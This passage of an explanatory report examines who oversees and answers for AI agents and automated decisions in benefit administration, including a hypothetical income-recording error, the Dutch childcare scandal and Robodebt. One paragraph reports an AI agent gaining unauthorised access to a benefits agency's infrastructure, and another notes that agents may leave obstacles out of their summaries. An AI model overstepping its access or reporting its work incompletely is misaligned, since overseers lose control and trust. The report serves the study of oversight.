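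Oversight and promotion of the project also overlap. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the project's national committee. His ministry plans to convert 75% of its own work and has created an award for the best agents, according to WAM's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership’s vision* (2026). An auditor who wanted to halt a popular agent would need to report to someone without an adoption target.

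### Who could stop each agent

Public information on the three programmes leaves most of the basic questions open:

| | Transportation | Social Security | UAE federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an agent? | No public answer | No named official, though Peltier wants several kinds of specialist involved | The Cabinet approves the services, and ministries test and approve agents in a national laboratory opened in October |
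| Who watches it? | No public answer | Staff who sample its work, in a unit not yet named | AI and human auditors, through the control tower |
| Who can stop it? | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer |
| What record does it leave? | No public answer | Test and sampling results, with no public plan for a full log | A log of actions and written reasoning, with no public rule on who may read it |

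The agencies may well have internal rules that they have not published. The gaps matter least at Transportation, where no agents are running yet, and most in the UAE, where agents are working. In US benefit programmes, the law also limits what an agency may delegate (see the section on US federal rules).

### One income report in three offices

A named person with the power to approve an AI system's work may still see too little of it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why by sorting what people call AI into five types: systems that follow rules people wrote, systems that learn rules from data that experts can inspect, systems that learn rules experts cannot inspect, general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and agents. A person can review each answer from a chatbot before using it. An agent takes a series of actions,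 often in several computer systems, so approving any single output may not cover everything it did.

Suppose the mother in the earlier example now receives food assistance and medical cover. The warehouse where she works cuts her hours, and her pay falls from $900 to $600 every two weeks. She claims partial unemployment pay, which many states offer in this situation, and reports the change to the food assistance office with a new payslip. The food assistance, medical cover and unemployment offices all use the same agent and share one income record.

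The payslip names the warehouse's payroll company, which does not match the employer on file. The agent concludes that she has taken a second job, so it adds the new $600 to the old $900 instead of replacing the old figure. It records $1,500 every two weeks, or $3,250 a month, when her real income is $1,300 a month.

| Office | What the agent does next | What the official sees | What the official does not see |
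|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | Drafts a notice ending her benefits | Two jobs and an income above the limit | That both jobs are the same job |
| Medical cover | Reads the new income and drafts a notice ending her cover | An income that another office has already accepted | The payslip and her message |
| Unemployment pay | Compares the record with her claim and prepares to stop payment | An employer she did not mention | That she had reported a cut in hours |

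Each official could check the draft against the record and correctly find that they agree. If the medical worker telephoned the food assistance office, a colleague there would confirm the $3,250. Three people in three departments would have signed, all relying on a match between two company names that none of them saw. This case goes wrong even if the agent completes every later step perfectly and reports its work accurately. Errors can also compound over later steps, and the agent may leave an obstacle out of its final summary.

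The error would also be hard to undo. Even if she appeals the loss of food assistance and the hearing official compares the payslips and reverses the decision, the other two offices may never hear of it, and the unemployment office may still suspect her of hiding a job. Each office can say that it applied its rules correctly to the shared record. The food assistance office can add that the technology department runs that record.

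Thompson advises describing a failure narrowly, so the useful question is who allowed the agent to enter a new employer in a record that three offices rely on without anyone looking at the payslip. The mother reported a fall in income and the record showed a rise, so that person or unit could have flagged the conflict with a simple rule that held the case until someone had compared the two.

### Separate units that wait for an event

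Researchers have little direct evidence on how public bodies handle AI agents. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen clearly studied systems whose learned rules even experts cannot inspect, and 11 studied general-purpose systems. None studied an agent. Fifty papers (55%) gave too little detail to tell which type of system they had studied.

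Selecting highly cited papers favors older work, so the selection may have missed recent studies of agents. Still, a minister who relies on the established literature would mostly be using evidence about older systems. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. The same caution applies to the Los Angeles experiment, because caseworkers judged one suggested answer at a time. The experiment cannot show how well they would supervise an agent that had already changed a record.

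*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) provides some evidence on the offices that would have to supervise AI agents. It draws on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The study found that separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as when they started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature, but oversight largely stopped after approval.

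This arrangement gives a data protection officer great power before an agent launches but very little afterwards. In the mother's case, the officer might have reviewed the agent when the food assistance office bought it, and again when it gained access to the shared record. But nobody would call the officer over a wrong match between two company names. The cybersecurity unit would have no reason to act either, since the agent had permission to make the change.

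The interviews also suggest that strong vetoes can hide problems. Project teams often saw the units as adversaries, and some officials described "self-censorship", in which teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to them. Officials reported better results where specialists from several departments worked together on a steering team. Only one of the six said their organisation had a dedicated AI body with formal authority.

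Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments whose work an agent does must take over much of its daily oversight, with some central coordination. Otherwise, the frequent events an agent produces would overwhelm communication between those departments and the oversight units. They infer this from how German agencies manage digital projects in general, since their interviews did not follow agents in use. They interviewed only six people, all of whom had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so the participants may know more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

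### What the remedies would cost

Continuous monitoring lets someone see what an agent is doing and step in before it finishes. It would suit the mother's case, because the harm began several steps before any official signed. But an agent produces far more to watch than a caseworker does. An agent that handles 200 cases a day in 20 steps each takes 4,000 actions. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of them would raise about 40 false alarms a day. If the alarms were spread at random, they would interrupt 18% of cases (1 − 0.99^20). At ten minutes per alarm, clearing them would take one employee almost seven hours.

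The officials Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that staff outside digital units already had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising faulty tools as an extra burden. Moving oversight to these staff without giving them time for it would create another crumple zone. The researchers recommend separate tools for technical staff and caseworkers, and that caseworkers help design theirs. Caseworkers need a short description of the error, such as "reported a fall, recorded a rise", instead of a page of system messages.

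A named owner solves a different problem. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, argues that every agent should have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or institution, and never use an employee's login. McMullen runs a company that sells controls for agents, so she has a commercial interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound, because if the agent used a caseworker's login, the record would wrongly show that the caseworker had entered the second job.

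Assigning an owner to an agent is easier on paper than in practice. An owner who cannot suspend the agent, see its log or pay for tests can be blamed for its errors but has little power to prevent them. Three offices also have to agree on one owner, or on what each of several owners is responsible for. The easiest choice would be the head of the food assistance office, where the agent made its mistake, but that person may have no authority over the medical cover office. An owner above all three offices would have that authority but would know less about each programme.

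Limited permissions can reduce the harm even if nobody notices the error. McMullen proposes that an agent receive a defined task, fixed limits and an end date, and that an agency be able to withdraw its authority everywhere at once. Gleason noted that a user who gives an agent their login may let it do everything they can do themselves. In the mother's case, the agent could have had permission to suggest a new employer but not to enter one. This would cause delays, since an official would have to confirm every genuine new job, and families whose income had fallen might wait longer for more help. The agency could let the agent raise benefits on its own but stop it before it reduces them, though this would lead to more overpayments. Under the new US rules, those errors could require a state to pay a share of its benefit bill.

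Independent logs matter most after something has gone wrong, because an agency with no record of its own has to accept the supplier's account of what happened and when. McMullen wants a record that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. She cites an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, the country's benefits agency. The agency learned of it in September, from OpenAI.

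Such a log would bring the mother's pay, medical cover and unemployment claim together in one place, so a leak would do more damage than a leak from any one office. The log may also be incomplete, because many public bodies still do part of their work on paper or in old systems. Schmitz and colleagues advise designers not to assume that they can observe every step. Officials would learn of a failure from the log only if someone read it in time. The log would help the mother at her appeal if the agency had recorded which later decisions used the false second job. The hearing official could then send the correction to all three offices, so she would not have to win the same argument two more times.

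## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than six years, Dutch officials reviewed benefit applications that software had selected for reasons they could not see. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software was a statistical model, not a language model, that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. It was only one of several causes of the scandal.

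Dutch parents pay a nursery or childminder, and the state covers between a third and 96% of the cost, depending on income. The tax authority's benefits office pays this share in advance and calculates the exact amount after the year ends, so a family may have to pay some back.

### How the model scored applications

Staff built the model in 2013 from past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave new applications and changes to existing ones a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

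The model used dozens of indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator, and the total determined the risk score. The finance ministry told parliament that the average score was 0.05 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and the number they reviewed depended on how many staff were free.

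One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough on its own to trigger a review. The office included this indicator partly because a criminal gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits and partly because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. But the law required only that foreign applicants live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

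The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The model kept another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which showed how long someone had been in the country. In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that this indicator was also linked to nationality. It also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected.

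The model also learned from officials' decisions on the cases it had selected. If officials recorded an application as incorrect because a document was missing, the model could learn to select more families who struggled with paperwork. The office added some randomly chosen cases to the training examples, which would have weakened this effect but not necessarily removed it.

### What the reviewing official knew

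The official received a file without the score or the reason for its selection. They checked the application against the legal conditions and could ask the parent for documents. Meanwhile, new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. According to the ministry, people who already received benefits kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), however, reports that selection led immediately to the suspension of benefits.

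Amnesty calls the model a black box that obstructed accountability. Parents and reviewing officials could not see how it produced a score, but the benefits office had the scorecards, and the regulator obtained eight of them. The office's data specialists could therefore have told an official which indicators had raised a score. Scores went unexplained because the office did not pass this information on. The model resembles the systems Rystrøm and colleagues describe, which learn rules that experts can inspect.

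Officials who knew that their pile contained risky applications could start from suspicion even without seeing the scores. They also could not tell that nationality had contributed to a selection, so they could not object to it. Still, there is an argument for withholding scores, because officials cannot defer to a score they cannot see.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

Until the end of 2019, the benefits office applied the law strictly. If a parent left even a small part of their own share of the childcare costs unpaid, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim all of it. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,500, of which the state paid €12,000 and the mother owed €500. If she paid only €400, the office could reclaim the full €12,000. If the office had instead covered the same 96% share of the €12,400 actually paid, she would have had to repay only €96. Poorer parents often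 faced larger debts because they had received more benefit.

The benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause allowing officials to make exceptions. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, at first upheld full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the office could consider whether a repayment was proportionate. The court shares responsibility for the harm, because for years its rulings gave managers a legal defence and left parents with no further appeal.

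Managers also added their own rules. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods. If parents marked as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority also labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, without checking individual cases. These parents then lost the right to repay in instalments. Separate fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and collectively treated their clients as suspects, assuming that 80% were fraudulent and 20% innocent. The tax authority had no figures to support that assumption.

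### How much of the harm involved the model

The best evidence on the model's part in the scandal comes from a 2024 study by the benefits office itself, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Two outside professors checked the study's design and results. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications for manual review, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of these cases.

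About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected were also recognised victims of the scandal, or roughly one in eight of the 43,000 victims the government had recognised by 2026. The share could be somewhat higher now, because the office counted the 5,500 in January 2024. Many of the wrongful repayments dated from before 2013, when the model did not yet exist, and the office never used it for the final settlement after each year.

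The study also compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was large. Each sample deliberately included 100 recognised victims. Among the other 500 in each, 146 applicants in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group were also recognised victims. Officials were slightly more likely to telephone applicants the model had selected, but the study found no sign that they treated these applicants more harshly.

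This suggests that the harm came mainly from what happened after a file reached an official. The researchers did not examine whether the model had picked the right people, so the finding does not show that the selection was fair. The comparison group was also not fully independent of the model, because the office had used data prepared for the model to find large, risky claims.

The samples also show why the high rate of reductions was poor evidence that the model worked. In 100 childcare cases where officials stopped the benefit after the model selected the case, they had sent 92 letters asking for information. They received no complete reply to 88 of them and sent a reminder in only 6 of those cases. A stopped benefit therefore often meant that paperwork was missing, not that the family had no right to the money. In some procedures, the office stopped payment when it sent the reminder,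 although the law required it to wait until the deadline passed.

### Warnings that managers received

In 2013, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. The benefits office explained it, and he or she replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. Managers therefore had a reason, from the model's first year, to examine whom it selected. They checked its technical performance and the money it recovered, but the ministry later found that they had hardly considered its output as a whole before late 2019.

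An employee who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 repeatedly told a supervisor that the benefits office was treating parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, reported that it was acting unlawfully. Neither warning changed the policy. In August 2017, the national ombudsman publicly criticised the disproportionate treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation.

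The objections were a sign of failure. In the 2024 study's sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. The sample does not give the exact rate for all cases, and some parents may have succeeded only because they sent missing papers later. Even so, such figures would have given a manager good reason to ask why so many decisions were changed on review.

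Managers' superiors and outside overseers sometimes received false information. In July 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, a statement it corrected in April 2019. In December 2021, parliament heard that the fraud teams investigating childcare agencies had not used the model's scores. The ministry corrected this in its letter of April 2022.

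| Level | What people there could have known | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing officials | The missing paper or payment and the size of the debt, but not the score or its cause | No prosecution |
| Objections staff and in-house lawyers | That some decisions were unfair or unlawful | Managers did not act on their warnings |
| Managers of the benefits office | The model's indicators, the internal warnings and the results of objections | No prosecution |
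| Ministers | The ombudsman's public criticism in 2017, and warnings from four advisory bodies in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could cause serious debt | The cabinet resigned in 2021 |
| Judges at the Council of State | The size of the debts in the cases before them | The court changed its position in 2019 |

### Resignation, fines and immunity

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month, two months before a scheduled election. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, since ministers had to explain themselves to parliament and faced a consequence. But all ministers faced the same consequence, whether or not they had been involved in running the benefits system, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to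 lead the next cabinet.

In 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry criticised the model's technical quality, the lack of any statistical correction for bias and the spread of its scores to other users. It found that use of the model had stigmatised people and led to unequal treatment.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 and announced another penalty the following April, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Computable reported that the data protection authority had planned to decide on a sanction by autumn 2020 but lacked the staff. The finance minister was legally responsible for the data, so the first fine came out of public money and no individual manager paid any of it.

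In May 2020, two of the ministry's state secretaries (junior ministers) reported their own tax authority to prosecutors after a criminal lawyer advised that it might have committed crimes. According to Nextens, the suspected crimes were discrimination in the exercise of its duties and a form of extortion in which officials knowingly demand or withhold money without a right to do so. In its letter (Openbaar Ministerie, 2021), the prosecution service explains that it examined whether there was a reasonable suspicion and whether immunity would prevent a case. In January 2021 it found no criminal suspicion and opened no investigation.

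Victims challenged that decision before an appeal court, whose ruling could not be appealed. The judges took a different view of the facts and found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had discriminated from November 2013 to 2019, while it was using a central register of suspected fraud. The judges still rejected the complaint, because the tax authority is part of the State, which is immune from prosecution. According to Taxence, this immunity extends to officials whose actions count as the State's own. The complainants' cases all dated from before 2016, so the time limit had also passed.

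As a result, no criminal court has examined what any particular official decided about these families. Prosecutors had also said that new facts would make little difference unless they showed that an official had acted for personal gain and not in what the official believed to be the public interest. A manager who enforced a harmful policy out of loyalty would remain immune under that test.

In 2026, the government told parliament that it had rediscovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal. Some may have been relevant to the parliamentary inquiries. Parents and business owners accuse officials of withholding or misappropriating evidence, a crime that carries up to four and a half years in prison, according to ANP's *Aangifte over datakluis*. In September, state secretary Eelco Eerenberg declined to report his own staff while it was unclear whether anyone had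 deliberately withheld documents, according to ANP's *Eerenberg wil nog geen aangifte tegen ambtenaren om datakluis*. Two investigations are under way.

### Did the unexplained score make blame hard to assign?

The score's opacity mostly does not explain the crushing repayments. In the example above, the official can see the unpaid €100 and the €12,000 demand without knowing anything about the score, and a full explanation of the score would not have changed either figure. Managers knew the repayment policy because they enforced it, and the Council of State could read the debts in the case files. Legal immunity protected officials from punishment, and before 2019 they could also point to the Council of State's rulings.

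The Dutch officials had a stronger claim to compulsion than to ignorance, Thompson's two excuses, because their instructions and the case law required them to demand everything back. Compulsion is a weaker excuse for the managers who wrote those instructions and ignored staff who said the instructions were unlawful. Elish's fear that front-line workers will take the blame did not come true here, at least in the criminal process, because immunity covered the whole chain of command.

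The score made discrimination harder to trace. A parent who did not know a model existed could not ask whether nationality had affected the selection, and the official could not have answered. The tax authority also kept poor records. It said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training. An employee had also deleted the results of separate searches by nationality.

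Even with complete records, many individual cases would have been uncertain. The ministry's analysis suggests that most selected people would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one characteristic had been different. But the scorecards were enough for a regulator to hold someone responsible for including nationality at all, without settling each case. EU law now covers such scores (see the section on European law).

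### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. It pays each victim at least €30,000, cancels or settles their debts, and provides free legal help, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February 2026, every parent had received a full assessment, but about 7,400 had objected to theirs. The average payment was just over €40,000, which implies a total of at least €1.7 billion, more than 600 times the first fine.

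Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation. About 19,000 had done so by March, and 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. Palmen, whose warning managers had ignored in 2017, now runs the recovery as state secretary. In September she told parliament that the government might miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The most popular route was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. A bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for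 municipal support, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

The compensation scheme has also paid people whom the tax authority may not have wronged. In 2026, a court found that the authority had not been biased against a family that had received more than €690,000. The government had assumed that the authority stopped the mother's benefit without warning, but the authority's log of letters showed repeated requests for evidence. Auditors did not verify that log until 2025, and thousands of other payments may have been based on the same assumption, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. The family's lawyer called the court's reasoning too simple and expected to appeal.

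Other families may be owed more than the scheme provides. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The mother had received €197,092 and her three children between €6,000 and €8,000 each, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The judges held that the State could have foreseen that years of mounting debt would hurt the whole family, and that it had given too little attention to the children. They treated the case as exceptional, so other children will have to prove that the State was careless towards them too.

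## Australia's Robodebt scheme and its chain of command

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme used no AI. A computer divided each person's earnings into equal fortnightly amounts, which anyone in the chain of command could have checked with a calculator. Officials and ministers therefore could not blame a model whose workings they could not see.

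The case is also unusually well documented. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what people at each level knew and what they did about it.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report earnings to the tax office as a single total for the year. Under income averaging, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and compared the result with what the person had reported.

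Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those months. Her employer's record covers the whole financial year, so the computer treats her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

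| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |

The computer calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, raising its demand to A$6,435.

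Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of her job. It works especially poorly for students because, as Austaxpolicy points out, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

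In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. The department could therefore expect to use averaging against most recipients, but it expanded the scheme. It had once reviewed 20,000 files a year, and from September 2016 it sent that many letters each week. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

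### The legal warning that Cabinet never received

The Department of Social Services, a separate body, was responsible for benefits policy and law. On 7 November 2014, one of its policy officials advised colleagues that averaging did not comply with the legislation and that he could not see how anyone could defend the resulting debts in court. In December, an in-house lawyer concluded more cautiously that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

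Social Services was slow to tell Human Services about the legal objection. Two Social Services officials later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they gave Human Services no sign of this at the time, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Human Services probably learned of the objection by telephone in January 2015. In a December 2014 draft proposal, its staff had ticked "yes" to having assessed the legal risk and "no" to needing legislation. The commission found no evidence that they had consulted a lawyer about either answer.

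In February 2015, Human Services included the warning in a briefing to its own minister, Marise Payne, and to Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the briefing, which contained Social Services' advice that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and the necessary changes to law and policy.

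Less than two weeks later, officials prepared a version of the proposal for Cabinet that omitted the warning and did not mention averaging. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials on 27 February that the revised scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. He had also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

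The two inquiries disagree about why other officials let this happen. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the proposal had really changed, because its projected 866,857 reviews and A$1.1 billion in savings were only slightly lower than before. The anti-corruption commission accepted that several officials honestly came to think averaging was lawful, since the department had long used it when staff could find no better evidence. Even on this account, the officials had a clear warning and no good legal reason to set it aside. The commission blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form.

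The two commissions also disagree about Morrison. In February he approved a briefing that mentioned the need for legislation, and in March he took a proposal to Cabinet that said none was needed. The Royal Commission thought he had failed to ask an obvious question. The anti-corruption commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and that ministers on the committee worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached documents. It added that if Morrison had asked, his department would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful.

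This is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, which was the question the anti-corruption commission had to decide, but a weaker one against a charge of carelessness. A minister who had been told that a scheme needed new legislation could have asked to see the legal advice. The only formal advice Social Services then had was the lawyer's sentence from December.

### What happened to each warning

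Later warnings also reached people with the power to act:

| Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and legal advice, 2014 | Both departments, then two ministers | Officials removed it before Cabinet decided |
| Staff concerns, from 2014 | Managers at Human Services | Went ahead with the scheme |
| Press reports and a charity's letter, December 2016 and January 2017 | Ministers | Defended the scheme |
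| Ombudsman's questions, 2017 | Both departments | Gave a misleading account of the legal advice |
| Tribunal decisions | Human Services | Corrected single cases and kept averaging |
| Outside lawyers' draft advice, 2018 | Social Services | Left it as a draft |
| Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | The government | Stopped relying on averaging alone |

Staff raised doubts before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other staff felt silenced when they spoke up, and some left the public service. When one of the department's lawyers worried about inaccurate debts, the solution was to refer to a "possible debt" and not quote an amount. According to Collins's evidence, colleagues agreed that internal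 reviews and appeals would deal with the risk. Recipients therefore had to find the department's mistakes, although many did not understand how it had calculated their debts.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister for human services to explain how averaging produced errors. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics and insisted that the system had not changed.

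The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry the same month and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Officials first sent an opinion, written by one of their lawyers after the inquiry began, that supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer had written it under pressure. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed its plans. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

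In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the scheme followed the law and raised accurate debts from the information available. His investigation might have exposed the scheme's lack of a legal basis, but ministers and officials instead cited his report as evidence that the scheme was lawful to anyone who questioned it. When he raised the legal issue again in 2018, officials reassured him and persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

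Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services followed each order but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which could have settled the point. Its agreements with Social Services required it to refer such decisions to that department. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with false debts could not easily find out that the same argument had already succeeded.

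In mid-2018, Human Services finally referred one of these decisions to Social Services. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, had also published an article criticising averaging. Social Services sought advice from a law firm, which wrote in an August draft that the law did not permit the department to determine benefits by averaging tax data. The firm never finalised the advice, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

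Robodebt ended only after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In March 2019, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish the first recipient's debt, and Human Services avoided a ruling by recalculating her debt as zero. It then asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, in which the court declared that the debt had no valid basis. On 19 November 2019, five years after the first written warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

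### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) puts that settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. Victims received A$112 million in additional compensation. They later reopened the case because of evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

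All of this money came from the public. When the judge approved the first settlement in 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He wrote that its flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. Later inquiries obtained much of the missing evidence about what they had known.

### Who faced consequences

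The Dutch cabinet resigned over its benefits scandal. In Australia, the government that had run Robodebt lost an election in May 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission that August. Many of the internal documents might never have become public without the change of government.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised ministers as well as officials. According to findings quoted by the Goulburn Post, Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for the scheme when it ended, had publicly cited statistics on debt accuracy that he knew could not be right. Robert replied that he had worked hard to obtain the legal advice and close the scheme. The commission named the people it referred to other bodies for investigation in a sealed chapter, so the public did not know who they were.

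The Public Service Commission examined whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. By June 2024, it had found breaches by four current and three former officials, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The total had reached 12 officials by September, when the Public Service Commissioner named only two of them, former Human Services heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Leon's 13 breaches included misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister that averaging was unlawful. She had told the Royal Commission that Robert at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme.

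Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote officials who still worked for them, but those who had left escaped such penalties. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary findings against former officials and former agency heads, which would at least put their responsibility on record.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially refused to investigate any of the six people referred to it. It said in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose penalties or compensate victims (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). After complaints from the public, the commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent former judge reconsidered the decision and ruled in February 2025 that an investigation was in the public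 interest.

The new investigation, under a deputy commissioner with no ties to the six, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026, it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four.

| | Role | Conduct inquiry, 2024 | Corruption inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services until 2017 | 12 breaches | Not corrupt |
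| Renée Leon | Head of Human Services from 2017 | 13 breaches | Not referred |
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | No findings published by name | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | No findings published by name | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | Outside its remit | Not corrupt |

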